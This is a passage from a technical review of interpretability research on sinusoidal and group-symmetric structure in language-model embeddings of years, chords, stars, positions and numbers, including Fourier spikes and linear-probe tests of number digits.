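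### Years and other open-ended sequences

Years do not wrap around, so 2020 is not a neighbour of 1700. If the statistic depends only on the interval, the table for the years is Toeplitz, and its eigenvectors need not be the waves of the DFT. For exponential decay, Karkada and colleagues found them exactly in the limit of many closely spaced years. They place the sequence on a line from −1 to 1. After centring, the components alternate between sin(kx) and cos(kx) minus its average, and the amplitude is √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)), as before. But the ends of the line now determine the frequencies:

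- for the sine components, n = 1, 3, 5, …, kₙ = (n + 1)π/2 − arctan(σkₙ);
- for the cosine components, n = 2, 4, 6, …, kₙ = nπ/2 + arctan(kₙ / (1 + σ(1 + σ)kₙ²)).

When σ = 1, the statistic falls by a factor of e over half the sequence. The first four components complete 0.65, 1.05, 1.56 and 2.02 cycles from end to end, and their singular values are in the proportions 1, 0.66, 0.45 and 0.35. No two values are equal, so the SVD determines each wave completely, including its phase. The ends of the sequence, like the borders in zero-padded convolutions, remove the freedom to rotate components into one another.

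A DFT describes these components less well than the SVD because it uses only waves that complete a whole number of cycles. It puts 62% of the third component's energy at frequency 2, 18% at frequency 1 and the rest at higher frequencies. An observer might mistake this single wave for a mixture of several signals. On an open-ended axis, it is therefore better to compute the singular vectors first and then fit each with a wave whose frequency need not be a whole number.

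The embeddings of historical years followed the predicted curves closely, except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that their co-occurrence statistics depend on more than the interval between years. Gemma's tokenizer splits years into digits, which also gave 1735, 1835 and 1935 similar representations.

Strong low-frequency waves also make an item's position in a sequence easy to decode. Karkada and colleagues proved for cyclic sequences that if amplitudes fall with frequency, the squared error of the best linear readout from r components shrinks at least as fast as about 1/r. The readout error followed this trend in their tests on the years 1900 to 2020.

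### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues also extended the result from shifts to other groups. They assumed that exactly one group operation turns any given word in a set into any other, and that applying the same operation to both words of a pair never changes their statistic. They proved that the embeddings then consist of matrix entries of the group's irreducible representations, with amplitudes that come from the text.

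The non-commutative example uses the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales. Transposition moves a chord up or down, inversion exchanges major and minor, and together they form a group with 24 elements. Averaging the co-occurrence table over this group reduced it to 19 free numbers, which still explained 82% of the variation. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to 82%.

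The strongest component was a pair of interleaved circles, one for major chords and one for minor chords, and it matched the prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The slowest wave is the leading one for months, but the leading wave for chords completes five cycles over the twelve semitones of an octave. Each semitone turns this wave by 150 degrees, so a fifth, which is seven semitones, turns it by 1,050 degrees, or 30 degrees backwards after removing full turns. Neighbours on the circle are therefore a fifth apart, as in the "circle of fifths" of music theory. The SVD ranks this wave first because it is the strongest in the music, but someone who looked only at low frequencies would miss it.

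The theory also covers continuous symmetries. If the statistic for two stars depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the components are spherical harmonics, the counterpart of Fourier waves on a sphere. They come in sets of three, five, seven and so on, with equal singular values within each set. Storan and colleagues reanalysed Mistral Large 2's activations for 188 stars and constellations, which earlier researchers had described as a sphere. The first four components came mainly from the set of three harmonics, and the next four mainly from the set of five. The first group has an extra component because one largely separates stars from constellations. Five of seven models showed this ordering.

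Their attempt to find the same pattern in text is less convincing. They started with 24 astronomy books and kept the four whose statistics correlated with the cosine of the angle between objects. The lowest harmonics reproduce exactly this cosine, so the selection favoured the result. The average cosine similarity was 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects, but they did not repeat the book selection for the shuffled data.

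### Position embeddings

Researchers found sinusoidal patterns in learned position embeddings before anyone had a theory explaining such patterns in embeddings of months. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Yamamoto and Matsuzaki that RoBERTa learned sinusoidal position embeddings, which help it attend to nearby tokens.

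Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, looked for such patterns in every layer. They averaged the residual stream at each position over thousands of texts and subtracted the overall average, which left one vector per position. The singular values of these vectors dropped sharply after the first few, and the estimated rank in GPT-2 was 11 or 12 on average. They also took the table of dot products between positions and applied a discrete cosine transform, a relative of the DFT that reflects the list at its ends instead of wrapping it around. The ten lowest frequencies on each axis accounted for 99.7% of the table in GPT-2.

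Song and Zhong also proved that a smooth table of dot products must be close to low rank, because a few slow cosine waves reproduce it with a small error. But smoothness doesn't imply translation symmetry, so attention could still work differently at the start of a text than at the end.

For attention, the table to inspect is PW_QKPᵀ, which holds the scores between positions, where the rows of P are the position vectors. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) assumes that such a table is Toeplitz. To test this, one can subtract each row's diagonal entry from the whole row, then replace each entry with the average of its diagonal and measure how much energy remains. The subtraction is needed because adding a constant to a row of scores doesn't change the softmax output. For example, a score that rises linearly with the attended position j is not Toeplitz, but it acts as a penalty on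 distance, because within a row j differs from minus the distance only by a constant.

Kamoda and colleagues split the attention scores in GPT-2's first layer into six terms, according to whether each side of the score comes from the token, the position or a bias. They found that the position embeddings have a linear component and a sinusoidal one, which together direct attention to nearby tokens. Describing these embeddings only as waves would therefore be incomplete, since a DFT spreads a straight line over many frequencies.

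Many newer models have no position table. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) uses a transformer's weights to chart the connections between its parts, and includes a position matrix only for models that have one. Song and Zhong's averaged vectors don't require a position table. In Llama 2, which uses rotary embeddings, these vectors were still low-rank but much weaker than in GPT-2. Their largest singular value was 14% of the largest for the activations as a whole, compared with 84% in GPT-2.

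### Number embeddings and addition

Numbers are the most-studied ordered set of tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, so one can compute a DFT over these 1,000 embedding rows in numerical order. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found that the Fourier spectra of number embeddings in many transformers have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports sparse, wave-like number embeddings in several model families. In tests on numbers in ordinary sentences, a readout based on sine waves was not systematically worse than the alternatives for any of the six models.

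Zhou and colleagues, and Kantamneni and Tegmark in 2025, also found that language models use periodic features when they add. The principle is the same one Nanda and colleagues found in modular addition. With a period of 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees. The numbers 7 and 8 correspond to 252 and 288 degrees, which add up to 540 degrees. This is a full turn plus 180 degrees, so the last digit of the sum is 5. Features with periods of 2, 5 and 10 can only supply the last digit, so the size of the answer has to come from features with longer periods or from some other kind of feature.

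Training on addition alone does not always produce these periods. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. Each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a carry, and the networks developed clear waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. When every number and answer fit in a single token, the frequencies varied with the optimizer and the random seed.

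### Spikes without readable digits

Fu and colleagues found the three spikes in every language model they examined, including models that are not transformers, and in older word embeddings. They also found spikes at the same periods in the training text itself, by taking the DFT of a list of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs. This is presumably because people write round numbers more often.

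This matters because the list contains one value per number and can't be a mechanism for arithmetic. It would also pass the shuffling test, since its periodic pattern is real and shuffling the numbers removes it. To see what else an embedding contains, Fu and colleagues tried to read n mod T with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings. They measured its success by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification.

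Several networks of roughly 300 million parameters were trained on the same 10 billion tokens. The transformer's embeddings gave a kappa of 85 for n mod 10, or about 87% accuracy. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer, but its kappa was near zero. The raw frequencies also scored at chance. The difference in optimizers can't explain the gap, because a transformer trained with the LSTM's optimizer still reached 72.

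The theorem behind this result connects the spectrum to averages. Group the N numbers by their remainder modulo T and average the embeddings in each group. Let Φ be the total power at the harmonics of period T, meaning the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T. Then

Φ/N = the average squared distance of the group averages from the overall average.

If Φ is zero, all the group averages are equal, and Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can then beat guessing. This is true of a probe fitted to all the numbers by logistic regression, the method they used, because equal averages make ignoring the embedding the best fit. Other linear rules can sometimes beat guessing. For example, if the numbers 0 to 5 have the embeddings −2, 2, 1, −1, 1 and −1, the embeddings of the even numbers and of the odd numbers both average zero, but predicting "even" for positive embeddings and "odd" for negative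 ones is right for four of the six.

A large Φ is not sufficient either, because it ignores how widely the numbers in each group scatter. The proof uses an embedding with a single coordinate,

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋,

where ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down. Only A affects Φ, since the second term has the same average in every group. If B is tiny, the numbers form T separate clusters, one per remainder. If B is larger than (T − 1)A, they lie along the line in their natural order, and the remainders repeat 0, 1, …, T − 1 over and over. A linear classifier can cut a line into at most T intervals, and within each complete cycle it gets exactly one number right. Its accuracy is therefore at most 1/T + (T − 1)/N, or 10.9% for the last digit of 1,000 numbers.

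This construction can have arbitrarily high power, but only a small spike. For T = 10, the power at period 10 is at most about 1.2 times that of the neighbouring frequencies. The LSTM provides stronger evidence that a prominent spike can be unreadable.

The LSTM's problem is one of direction. A spectrum that adds up the power over all hidden coordinates doesn't show whether the periodic signal lies in directions where the numbers of one group are close together or far apart. Let S_B be the covariance matrix of the group averages and S_W the average covariance within the groups. Fisher's discriminant is the largest value of

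(vᵀS_Bv) / (vᵀS_Wv)

over all directions v. For period 10 it was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. The scatter within the LSTM's groups was also very uneven, with its largest variance 8,569 times its smallest. Adding residual connections to the LSTM lowered this ratio to 1,048 and raised the kappa for n mod 10 to 39.

Further experiments show that the spikes and the readable digits have different origins. When Fu and colleagues altered the transformer's training text or limited which tokens could interact, the spikes stayed nearly identical in every case, but the probe results varied.

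| Training condition | Kappa for n mod 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| No number can interact with another | 45.0 |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Number sequences swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Each number redrawn at random, with the same overall frequencies | chance |

How often each number occurs is enough to produce the spikes, but readable digits require information about which words and numbers occur together. Large pretrained models have learned this, with a kappa of at least 98 for periods 2, 5 and 10 in models from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.

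A spike in the spectrum of a number embedding therefore needs at least two further tests. The first is to compare the spectrum with that of the raw token frequencies and fit a probe, scored only on numbers it has not seen, because a linear classifier can usually fit any labels when 1,000 embeddings have 1,024 dimensions. Fu and colleagues used tenfold cross-validation for this or a similar reason. Fisher's discriminant then shows which directions separate the groups. It combines the two decompositions, because the Fourier period determines the groups and an SVD of their averages gives the directions, after the space is rescaled so that the scatter within groups is equal in all directions.

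The second test is whether the pattern has a causal role in the model's computation. Fu and colleagues criticize earlier studies, including that of Nanda and colleagues, for inferring modular structure from spectra, but Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies and measured the loss. For language models, Fu and colleagues offer only indirect evidence that the models use the waves. When they fine-tuned two of their transformers on addition, the one with readable digits learned faster than the one trained on randomly redrawn numbers. But the second model had also missed everything else a model can learn about numbers from real text, so the waves may not explain the difference. A more direct test would remove from the embeddings the directions that separate last digits, and check whether the model then makes more last-digit errors in its sums than after removing equally many random directions.
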